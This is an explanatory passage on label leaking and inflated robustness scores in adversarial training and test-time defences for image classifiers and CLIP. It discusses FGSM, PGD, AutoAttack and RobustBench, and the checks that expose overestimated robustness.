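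Altering the labels raised the reported scores more than changing the attack did. Under 20-step PGD, training on FGSM with a random start scored 42.9%, and targeting the most confusing class instead added half a point. Altering the labels as well raised the score to 55.3%. The best version, which trained for longer at a budget of 4, scored 66.9% at a test budget of 8, and 59.3% against a 1,000-step attack with a different loss.

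A year later the same two researchers dropped the label from the attack altogether. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, argue that aiming at a class other than the true one "cannot fully eliminate" leaking. Their attack perturbs a whole batch together. It compares the network's internal features for the clean images $x_i$ with those for the perturbed images $x'_j$, and tries to increase the cost of matching one set to the other:

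$$\mathcal{D} = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(x_i, x'_j)$$

Here $c$ is one minus the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, and $T$ specifies how much of each clean image to match with each perturbed one. As with Miyato's objective, the distance is zero when the images haven't changed, so the attack starts from random noise. The true label is used only afterwards, when the network trains on the perturbed images.

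Because $\mathcal{D}$ is a minimum over $T$, it can be zero even when an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack swapped the features of a dog image and a cat image. The network would get both wrong, but each clean image would have a perfect match in the perturbed set, so $\mathcal{D}$ would be zero. Maximising $\mathcal{D}$ therefore doesn't favour such swaps, although a defence should withstand them. This might leave gaps in the training, but Zhang and Wang present the freedom from class boundaries as an advantage.

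Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested both defences on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. They used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that counts an image as a failure if any one of them succeeds. Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss computed from differences between the class scores:

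| Defence | Clean | Originally reported | PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with score differences | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 26.9% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

The two defences designed to avoid leaking lost 40 and 24 points. The bilateral network still lost 32 points when compared with its 59.3% under the longest attack in the original paper. The cross-entropy attack confirmed the original claims, so a lack of steps was not the main reason for the overestimate. Croce and Hein point out that cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a network is very confident, because the computer rounds tiny values to zero and a sign step then has no direction to follow. They demonstrate this on another defence, and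 it may not be the cause here.

Label leaking did not cause these two scores to fall, since neither network had done better on attacked images than on clean ones. Both networks had a weakness that removing the label does not fix. The PGD-trained network lost only three points and was the most robust of the three, even though its training used the true label at every step.

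## Can a defence applied at test time leak labels too?

In the experiments so far, the networks that read labels from perturbations had all trained on attacked images. In *ReACT-CLIP*, a preprint proposing a defence of the same name, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) found that labels can also leak through defences that involve no training.

The defences protect CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP turns each image or sentence into a list of numbers, called its features, and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's features with those of one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a tiger", and picks the class whose sentence matches best. This works on many datasets without further training, but a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 1 cuts CLIP's average accuracy on twelve datasets from 66.5% to 3.4%.

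Because adversarial training is costly and often lowers clean accuracy, some researchers leave CLIP's weights frozen and intervene only when an image arrives. Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, proposed a defence known as AOM, which makes several copies of the image with random noise and averages their features into an "anchor". It then moves the original features $f$ towards the anchor or past it:

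$$\tilde f = f + \alpha\,(f_{anchor} - f)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the features stay unchanged, at $\alpha = 1$ they move to the anchor, and above 1 they move past it. The method relies on noise disrupting an attack more than it disrupts the image's visible content, so that the anchor is closer to the clean features than the attacked features are. AOM corrects every image. *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas, 2026) introduced Defend-CLIP, which applies the same correction only to images whose features respond to noise as those of attacked images usually do.

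### How undoing an attack can reveal the label

A simplified model with two classes shows where the label gets in. Let $m$ be the margin of the true class on the clean image, positive when CLIP is right. Suppose the attack lowers the margin by $D$, and the noise undoes a share $\rho$ of that movement. After the correction, the margin is

$$m - D + \alpha\rho D = m + (\alpha\rho - 1)\,D$$

If $\alpha\rho$ is below 1, some of the damage remains. If it is above 1, the correction moves the features back past their starting point, and the image ends up with a larger margin than it had before the attack. With $D = 1$ and $\rho = 0.7$, the results are:

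| Clean margin | Label used in the attack | After attack | Corrected, $\alpha = 1.2$ | Corrected, $\alpha = 2.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 (right) | True | −0.8 | +0.04 (right) | +0.88 (right) |
| −0.2 (wrong) | True | −1.2 | −0.36 (wrong) | +0.48 (right) |
| −0.2 (wrong) | Predicted | +0.8 | −0.04 (wrong) | −0.88 (wrong) |
| −0.2 (wrong) | No attack | −0.2 | −0.2 (wrong) | −0.2 (wrong) |

The leak is in the second row. CLIP had already misclassified the image, but the attacker still used the true label to push the features further from the true class. Reversing that push moves the features towards the true class, and a strong enough correction moves them into it. The defence can do this without receiving the label because the attacker used the label to calculate the direction of the push.

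The formula also explains how a stronger attack could raise accuracy. When $\alpha\rho$ is above 1, the gain grows with $D$, as long as the noise still undoes the same share of the attack.

### How large is the leak?

Malik and colleagues attacked all 142,606 test images in the twelve datasets with PGD, using the true label even when CLIP had misclassified the clean image. They then applied the correction with many combinations of noise level and $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 2.4, the highest value they tried, and the best noise level for each budget, the accuracies were as follows:

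| Budget | Accuracy after attack and correction | Excess over undefended CLIP on clean images | Smallest possible share of clean errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | +7.0 points | 21% |
| 4 | 81.9% | +15.4 points | 46% |
| 8 | 80.6% | +14.1 points | 42% |
| 16 | 85.3% | +18.8 points | 56% |

(The accuracies are averages that give each dataset equal weight.)

Malik and colleagues also counted the corrected errors directly. At the peak, CLIP correctly classified about two thirds of the images it had originally misclassified. The dataset sizes and CLIP's accuracy on each imply about 42,700 clean errors, so roughly 28,000 were corrected. More than a third of the clean errors are in EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite pictures, so it strongly influences the pooled count.

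Average accuracy passed the clean level of 66.5% when $\alpha$ reached about 1.4 to 1.5, whatever the budget. In the simplified model, the attack starts to help at $\alpha = 1/0.7 = 1.43$. The close match is partly due to the choice of 0.7, and real images differ in how much of the attack the noise undoes. But overshooting does seem to be the important factor. A researcher who tuned $\alpha$ on these scores would always choose the highest value available.

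No one had published a score of 85.3% for either defence, and the published settings leak much less. At Defend-CLIP's settings of $\alpha = 1.2$ and a fixed noise level, Malik and colleagues found that leaked labels added 3.7, 4.5, 2.3 and 0.5 points at budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16. They add less at the larger budgets because the fixed noise level is too low to undo much of a strong attack.

Brahma and Biswas's own results support the estimate at a budget of 4. Their accuracy under attack averages 51.1% on the same twelve datasets, compared with 46.9% when Malik and colleagues attacked only the images that CLIP had classified correctly. The gap of 4.3 points (before rounding) is close to the reported 4.5. On EuroSAT, Brahma and Biswas report higher accuracy under attack (37.9%) than on clean images (31.1%), the same pattern that first revealed label leaking on ImageNet. Under the stricter scoring,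 Defend-CLIP's accuracy under attack on EuroSAT is only 19.9%.

CLIP's clean error rate can't fully explain the inflation, although Malik and colleagues say the inflation tracks it because every clean error is a chance for a label to leak. CLIP misclassifies 80% of the aircraft photographs in one dataset, yet the two papers' scores for Defend-CLIP on that dataset differ by only 0.8 points. EuroSAT and the two CIFAR datasets account for about 70% of the total gap. The scores come from separate runs by different groups, so small differences on a single dataset mean little.

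### What does the control prove?

Malik and colleagues tested whether Defend-CLIP's correction could fix CLIP's mistakes even without an attack, since averaging predictions over several versions of an image can improve accuracy. They applied the correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them first. Almost none became correct at any noise level, whereas tens of thousands did when the images were attacked first.

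This is strong evidence that the correction depends on something the attack supplies. It rules out the explanation that the defence was repairing ordinary mistakes and the attack was incidental. In the simplified model, this corresponds to comparing the second row of the table with the fourth.

But the control doesn't isolate the true label, because it removes the whole attack. The next test would be the third row, an attack on the same images using CLIP's wrong prediction. Under the model, the correction would then push the features back towards the wrong class. Malik and colleagues didn't report this test. They define leakage as a clean error that becomes correct after attack and correction, without the label-free comparison in Kurakin and colleagues' definition. Most of the 28,000 images would probably meet Kurakin and colleagues' definition too, since it is hard to see how the attack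 could point the correction at the right class so often except through the true label.

### Why didn't the iterative attack prevent it?

Using an iterative attack does not guarantee that labels won't leak. Label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks in the 2016 experiments, but it occurred with the attack on CLIP, which took ten gradient steps.

The two results are compatible because the label leaks in a different way. The 2016 network had to learn, over many training images, which patterns of pixel changes went with which class. AOM and Defend-CLIP instead estimate how the features of a single image have moved and reverse the movement, so the perturbations for a class need not have anything in common. They only have to be fragile enough for noise to disturb them. Kurakin and colleagues' explanation, that iterative perturbations are too varied to recognise, could still hold for networks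 that learn to infer labels from perturbations, but not for a fixed procedure for undoing attacks.

### What remains after the scores are corrected?

For their main results, Malik and colleagues attack only the images that CLIP classifies correctly and pass the others through the defence unchanged. They report that no setting of the two older defences then exceeds 66.5%, and that "every symptom of leakage disappears at once".

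That is true if the benchmark is CLIP without a defence, but not if each defended model is compared with its own accuracy on clean images. AOM lowers clean accuracy to 50.6%, but under the corrected scoring it gets 55.9% on images attacked with a budget of 1. With 100 PGD steps, on nine of the datasets, it scores 51.9% on clean images and 61.1% at a budget of 4. Apart from small variations due to the random noise, the scores under attack must still overestimate AOM's robustness.

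The likely cause is damage to clean images. AOM corrects every image, even clean ones, and moves many of the clean ones out of the right class. On attacked images, the same correction can undo the attack. This excess can occur without a leak in the 2016 sense, because predicted-label attacks on the same images would produce it too.

An early version of ReACT-CLIP had the same problem. The defence adjusts the noise level to each image and uses a test to decide whether to correct the image. With a simpler version of that test, it scored 80.4% on clean pet photographs and 86.1% on attacked ones at a budget of 4. The simpler test passed only 32.5% of the clean pet images that CLIP classified correctly, so the defence altered the rest needlessly. The final version passes 87.4% of them, and it scores slightly higher on clean images (85.4%) than under attack (84.6%).

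Malik and colleagues have an interest in showing that rival defences are weaker than reported. But the final version of their own defence, ReACT-CLIP, uses $\alpha = 2$, well into the range where leaking is severe, so the stricter scoring probably lowers its score more than its rivals'. The control and the agreement with Brahma and Biswas's figures are also fairly convincing evidence that the leak is real.

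The robustness claimed for ReACT-CLIP is much less certain. It scores 58.5%, 61.0%, 59.9%, 59.8% and 58.9% at budgets of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, while the older defences fall below 5% at 32. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower score at a budget of 1 to the difficulty of detecting weak attacks. This is plausible, but it means an attacker with a budget of 4 would do better to use only part of it.

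More importantly, all of these attacks target CLIP alone. The attacker knows CLIP's weights but doesn't know that a defence will process the image afterwards. This assumption is common, and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) makes it too, as do Liu and colleagues, whose work is discussed below. ReACT-CLIP's scores of 58% to 61% under AutoAttack also depend on it, so they are weak evidence of how well the defence would do if AutoAttack targeted it and CLIP together. An attacker who knew about the correction could look for perturbations that survive noise, or that cause the correction to push the features the wrong way. The tests don't show how much robustness any of these defences would retain against such an attacker.

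The evidence for leaking is also narrow, because Malik and colleagues measured it only for AOM and Defend-CLIP, both on one version of CLIP. The defence in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* instead adds a second perturbation to the image to counter the attack. Brahma and Biswas's figures for it average 21.2% on the twelve datasets at a budget of 4, and Malik and colleagues' stricter scoring gives 23.3%. These results show no sign of inflation, which fits Malik and colleagues' view that the problem mainly affects defences that correct features.

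### Other reports of higher accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack can also slightly exceed clean accuracy without any correction at test time. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), a paper on another defence for CLIP, includes TeCoA, an adversarially trained version of CLIP, as a comparison. It reports that TeCoA scored 30.6% on clean images and 31.4% under 10-step PGD at a budget of 1, on a group of datasets that test unfamiliar kinds of image. The attack also had hardly any effect on TeCoA in several other groups, so a nearly harmless attack and random variation might be enough to explain the difference.

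The paper's own defence may show a larger effect. According to Paper Notes' *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, an online summary, the defended model scored 22.7% on clean aircraft photographs and 31.2% on attacked ones, while undefended CLIP scored 23.1% on the clean set. Leaking could explain why the defended model's score on attacked images was eight points above undefended CLIP's clean score, but damage to clean images can't. However, these figures are second-hand, and the summary includes no label-free comparison.

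*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones as an achievement. Its defence makes 31 altered versions of an image by cropping, compression, blurring and similar changes, then keeps the 16 images with the most confident predictions, counting the original. If the features of these versions have all shifted in much the same direction, the defence treats the image as attacked and moves its features further in that direction. Under 100-step PGD at a budget of 4, average accuracy was higher than on clean images, both across ten specialised datasets and across ImageNet and four of its variants.

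Liu and colleagues give nearly the same explanation as Malik and colleagues, that attacks computed from true labels contain information about where the correct class lies, which the defence can recover. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to use the information, whereas Malik and colleagues take it as a reason to discard the extra correct answers. Malik and colleagues' view is more convincing as an account of security, because someone trying to cause errors has no reason to attack an image that CLIP already gets wrong, and without that attack the defence has no label information to recover.

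## How far can leaked labels inflate a robustness figure, and which checks expose it?

At their published settings, the CLIP defences gained only a few points from leaked labels. A robustness score can be wrong by far more than that. Mądry and colleagues trained two sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10, a simple network and one with layers ten times as wide, using clean images, FGSM images or PGD images. They then tested every network at a budget of 8:

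| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

FGSM training gave no protection against PGD. The FGSM-trained network scored 0.0% under that attack, which means it got fewer than five of the 10,000 test images right. PGD training did better against PGD, but the FGSM scores alone would suggest that FGSM training is far better (95.1% against 56.1% for the wide network) and that FGSM is no longer a threat. The clean scores alone would show only a drop of about five points in accuracy from FGSM training.

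Mądry and colleagues explain that a network can overfit to the very restricted set of perturbations FGSM produces, and they call this label leaking. They use the term more loosely than Kurakin and colleagues, whose definition requires a comparison with an attack that doesn't use the true label. Without that comparison, the table can't show how much of the 90.9% or 95.1% depended on the label. The explanation applies only to large budgets. At small ones, according to Mądry and colleagues, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds much the same perturbations as PGD, which makes it a reasonable attack to train on.

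### Corrected mistakes and false survivors

An image that a network classifies correctly under an attack may be robust, meaning that no perturbation within the budget fools the network. If it isn't robust, it must be one of two things:

- A **corrected mistake** is an image that the network gets wrong when clean and right under the attack.
- A **false survivor** is an image that the network gets right both when clean and under the attack, although some other perturbation within the budget would fool it.

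If $C$ is the share of corrected mistakes in the test set and $F$ the share of false survivors, then

$$A_{adv} - A_{rob} = C + F$$

$C$ can't exceed the clean error rate, so it can add up to 23.4 points to the score of the FGSM-trained ImageNet network but less than one point on MNIST. $F$ can be as large as the clean accuracy.

The networks of Mądry and colleagues have practically zero robust accuracy, so their whole FGSM score is inflation. In the simple network, corrected mistakes account for between 3.5 points (the excess over clean accuracy) and 12.6 points (all of the clean errors). False survivors account for the rest, at least 78.3 of the 90.9 points. In the wide network, they account for at least 85.4 of the 95.1 points. Most of the inflation therefore comes from images that the networks already classified correctly, although the excess over clean accuracy is what draws attention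 to these networks.

A count on 100 images makes the split easier to see. The totals below match the wide FGSM-trained network after rounding, while the four inner numbers are invented, since the published averages don't determine them:

| | Right under FGSM | Wrong under FGSM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong when clean | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

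Adversarial accuracy is 95%. Counting every clean mistake as a failure lowers it to 88%, because the network misclassifies 7 of every 100 images when they are clean but classifies them correctly when they are perturbed. But PGD fools this network on practically every image, so the remaining 88% doesn't reflect real robustness either, and the stricter rule removes only 7 points of a roughly 95-point overestimate.

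Some papers instead count an attack as successful if it changes the network's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right, a rule Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote. By that rule, FGSM succeeded on 9 to 12 images here, depending on how many wrong answers it replaced with other wrong answers. That count would include seven images on which FGSM corrected a wrong prediction.

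Counting clean mistakes as failures gives a stricter score, but leaked labels can still inflate it. A network that infers labels from perturbations can also use them to stay correct on images it already classified correctly when clean. The stricter score counts those images as successes even if the network would have misclassified them without the leaked label.

### Is accuracy under attack higher than clean accuracy?

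If a network's adversarial accuracy is higher than its clean accuracy, the attack must have corrected some of its mistakes. Readers can check for this when a paper reports both figures, but the clean figure has to come from the defended network. The wide FGSM-trained network has 90.3% accuracy on clean images and 95.1% on adversarial ones. Comparing that 95.1% with the ordinary network's clean accuracy of 95.2% would hide the excess.

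This check misses any leak smaller than the damage the attack does. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack makes 25 of those answers wrong but corrects 15 of the 20 mistakes. Adversarial accuracy is then 70%, ten points below clean accuracy, which looks believable for a fairly good defence. Without the corrected mistakes, it would be 55%. The 79 leaked labels on MNIST went unnoticed in this way for two years, and Defend-CLIP's score at a budget of 4 included about 4.5 points of leakage but was still well below CLIP's clean accuracy.

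### Does accuracy fall as the attack gets stronger?

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients. A year later, Carlini and colleagues included similar tests in a longer checklist. Both lists focus on gradient masking, so their tests mainly detect false survivors, though some also reveal corrected mistakes.

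One of the five signs is an attack that doesn't succeed more often when it has a larger budget. Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so accuracy under a well-run attack shouldn't either. The comparison with clean accuracy is the same test with zero as the smaller budget. Testing several budgets can also reveal accuracy that dips and then rises, which a single comparison would miss. For example, the ImageNet network trained on least-likely-class steps scored higher at a budget of 8 than at 2.

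Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, so no classifier should do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on the 0 to 1 scale.

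Checking whether accuracy rises with the perturbation budget can miss a score that falls steadily but is far too high at every budget. When accuracy does rise, researchers can improve the estimate without a new attack by counting any image misclassified at one budget as misclassified at all larger ones. This removes the rise, but vulnerable images that the attack missed at every tested budget still count as robust.

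### Does a single step do better than many?

Iterative attacks should be stronger than single-step ones. If a single-step attack succeeds more often, the iterative attack probably got stuck at a poor local solution, and researchers should not rely on its score.

This check tests whether the iterative attack is working properly. The FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues pass it easily, because PGD is far more effective against them than FGSM. The PGD result itself exposes their weakness, particularly when compared with the FGSM result. The gap between the two is 27 and 29 points for the two ordinary networks and 8 and 10 for the PGD-trained ones. For the FGSM-trained networks it is 91 and 95, so their FGSM scores contain almost no information about robustness.

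An iterative attack can also be too weak. Against a PGD-trained MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy with 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% with 100 steps from 20 starting points. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't succeed more often. They expect attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at a budget of 8 to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1. Taking more steps doesn't rule out corrected mistakes, however, since the CLIP defences leaked labels under 10-step PGD.

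### Has the network trained on the attack?

Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack seems to be the strongest available, because training may have tuned the defence to it. For the networks of Mądry and colleagues, testing with PGD as well as FGSM is enough to expose the inflated robustness figure.

A new attack exposes label leaking only if it differs from the training attack in a relevant way. Mądry and colleagues also tried the random-step attack, which Tramèr and colleagues had designed to escape misleading gradients. It had worked well on ImageNet but had almost no effect here. The simple FGSM-trained network scored 90.4% and the wide one 95.0%, both above their clean accuracies. A researcher who relied on this attack would have concluded that the FGSM result was genuine.

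Testing with several kinds of attack is therefore safer than using one. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues that scored 93.5% on clean images. Accuracy was 89.5% under Croce and Hein's version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, but fell to 0.0% when the attack used a loss based on differences between class scores. Random search is also useful because it needs no gradients. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random perturbations per image, which should not find an adversarial example where a gradient-based attack has failed.

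### Do attacks made on another model work better?

A transferred attack, computed on another network, should do less damage than one computed on the target itself, because it uses less information about the target. If it does more damage, the target's gradients are probably misleading.

Mądry and colleagues ran this test with networks that started from different random weights. The table shows the accuracy of the simple FGSM-trained network, which scored 87.4% on clean images:

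| Network used to compute the attack | FGSM | 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Another simple network, ordinary training | 64.2% | 66.3% |
| Another simple network, FGSM training | 90.7% | 40.3% |
| Another simple network, PGD training | 60.9% | 58.4% |

The target's accuracy falls to 64.2% on FGSM images made with an ordinary network but rises to 90.9% on FGSM images made with the target itself. This difference would have been a clear warning even without a PGD test.

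Carlini and colleagues advise transferring attacks from a model as similar to the target as possible, which here would be another FGSM-trained network. FGSM examples from that network hide the problem, because accuracy on them stays about three points above the clean level, but PGD examples from it are the strongest transferred attack in the table. A similar model is a good source of attacks as long as the attack isn't the one both networks trained on. Carlini and colleagues also recommend transferring attacks from the undefended model, which exposes the problem whether the attack is FGSM or PGD.

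The 90.7% is also evidence about how labels leak, because the perturbations came from a different network and still corrected some of the target's mistakes. On FGSM images from the same kind of source, an ordinary network scored only 74.0% and a PGD-trained one 78.1%, each below the clean accuracy for its kind of training. So the FGSM-trained networks seem to have learned a way of using perturbations that works across separately trained copies. Curvature in one network's loss along its own gradient can't easily explain this, although these networks shared a training method and a dataset.

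A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. The wide PGD-trained network kept 85.6% accuracy on FGSM images generated from an ordinary wide network, but only 45.8% on PGD images generated against the network itself.

### Was the attack adapted to the defence?

Carlini and colleagues consider the most important part of an evaluation to be adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the specific defence being tested. They think the attacker should have access to the whole defence, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of it. The CLIP defences faced that kind of unaware attacker.

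Athalye and colleagues showed how much this can matter. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or unusable. They adapted their attacks to each problem:

- Where a defence had a step with no useful gradient, they ran it normally but substituted a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- Where a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.
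- Where a long internal calculation made gradients vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in terms of a different variable.

These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on faulty gradients, and it kept its 47% accuracy.

A network that infers labels from perturbations is vulnerable to an adaptive attack, because the attacker can compute the perturbation from a false label. The random-label test by He and colleagues was in effect such an attack. Their network trained at a budget of 16 nearly always predicted the random label, so a single step would have fooled it on most images. Ordinary FGSM can't reveal this weakness because it always uses the true label.

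Adaptive attacks are limited by the attacker's skill and effort. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) cites later work by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke many defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

### How do AutoAttack and RobustBench score clean mistakes?

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks by Croce and Hein. The leaderboard's definition of robust accuracy allows a perturbation of zero, so any clean image the model misclassifies counts as a failure.

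AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each on the images that have survived so far. If $S_0$ is the set of images that the model classifies correctly when clean, and $a_k$ is attack number $k$, then

$$S_k = \{\, i \in S_{k-1} : f(a_k(x_i)) = y_i \,\}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{|S_4|}{n}$$

Once an image is removed from the set, it is never added back, so the score can't exceed clean accuracy or include an image that the model misclassifies when clean but classifies correctly after an attack. On the 100 images above, FGSM would reduce the count from 90 to 88, and PGD would then reduce it to 0.

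This is also why AutoAttack can safely use true labels. The model classifies every image in $S_0$ correctly before the attack, so an attacker could get the true label by running the model. A real attacker would often know the label just by looking at the picture. The FGSM evaluations mistakenly credited the defence for images that it had misclassified before the attack.

The rule does not address false survivors, which AutoAttack can only reduce by using varied attacks. A CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues shows the benefit of this variety. Its accuracy was 79.3% on clean images and 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% under the four attacks used separately. Those four figures average 43.0%, but counting an image as lost if any attack succeeds gives 18.5%, lower than under any single attack. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4%.

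Even 18.5% was too high, because accuracy fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, had been the most effective of the four attacks, and a gradient-free attack doing best is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

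RobustBench also restricts which models may enter. A model must have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust. AOM and Defend-CLIP use random noise, so the second rule would disqualify them.

RobustBench and AutoAttack are still the usual standards. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues call AutoAttack a widely recognised standard, but argue that researchers have not studied its individual components enough. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

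In 2026, Malik and colleagues recommended a scoring rule for CLIP defences that is close to the RobustBench rule but slightly more lenient. They attack the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, including any that the defended model misclassifies without an attack. This is how AOM could score higher under attack than on clean images. If the defended model's clean mistakes counted as failures, that could not happen, apart from variation due to the random noise.

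### How does label leaking compare with data leakage?

Label leaking resembles data leakage, a more familiar machine learning problem in which test inputs contain information about the answer that would not be available in use. For example, a model might predict pneumonia from hospital records that include antibiotics prescribed after the diagnosis. The model may do very well in testing and then fail on new patients, who don't have a prescription yet. In label leaking, the information enters through FGSM, which uses the true label to alter the input before the model classifies it.

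An analyst could find the antibiotics by looking through the hospital data, and removing them would give a fair test. The CIFAR-10 evaluation creates its leak when it attacks the test images, so inspecting or replacing the images would not help. Removing the label from the attack would still leave the false survivors.

They also differ in whether the leaked information is available in use. New patients have no prescription, but someone attacking a classifier may well know what a photograph shows. The attacker can keep that information from the model by leaving misclassified images alone or by computing the perturbation from a false label, so a defence can't rely on receiving the true label.
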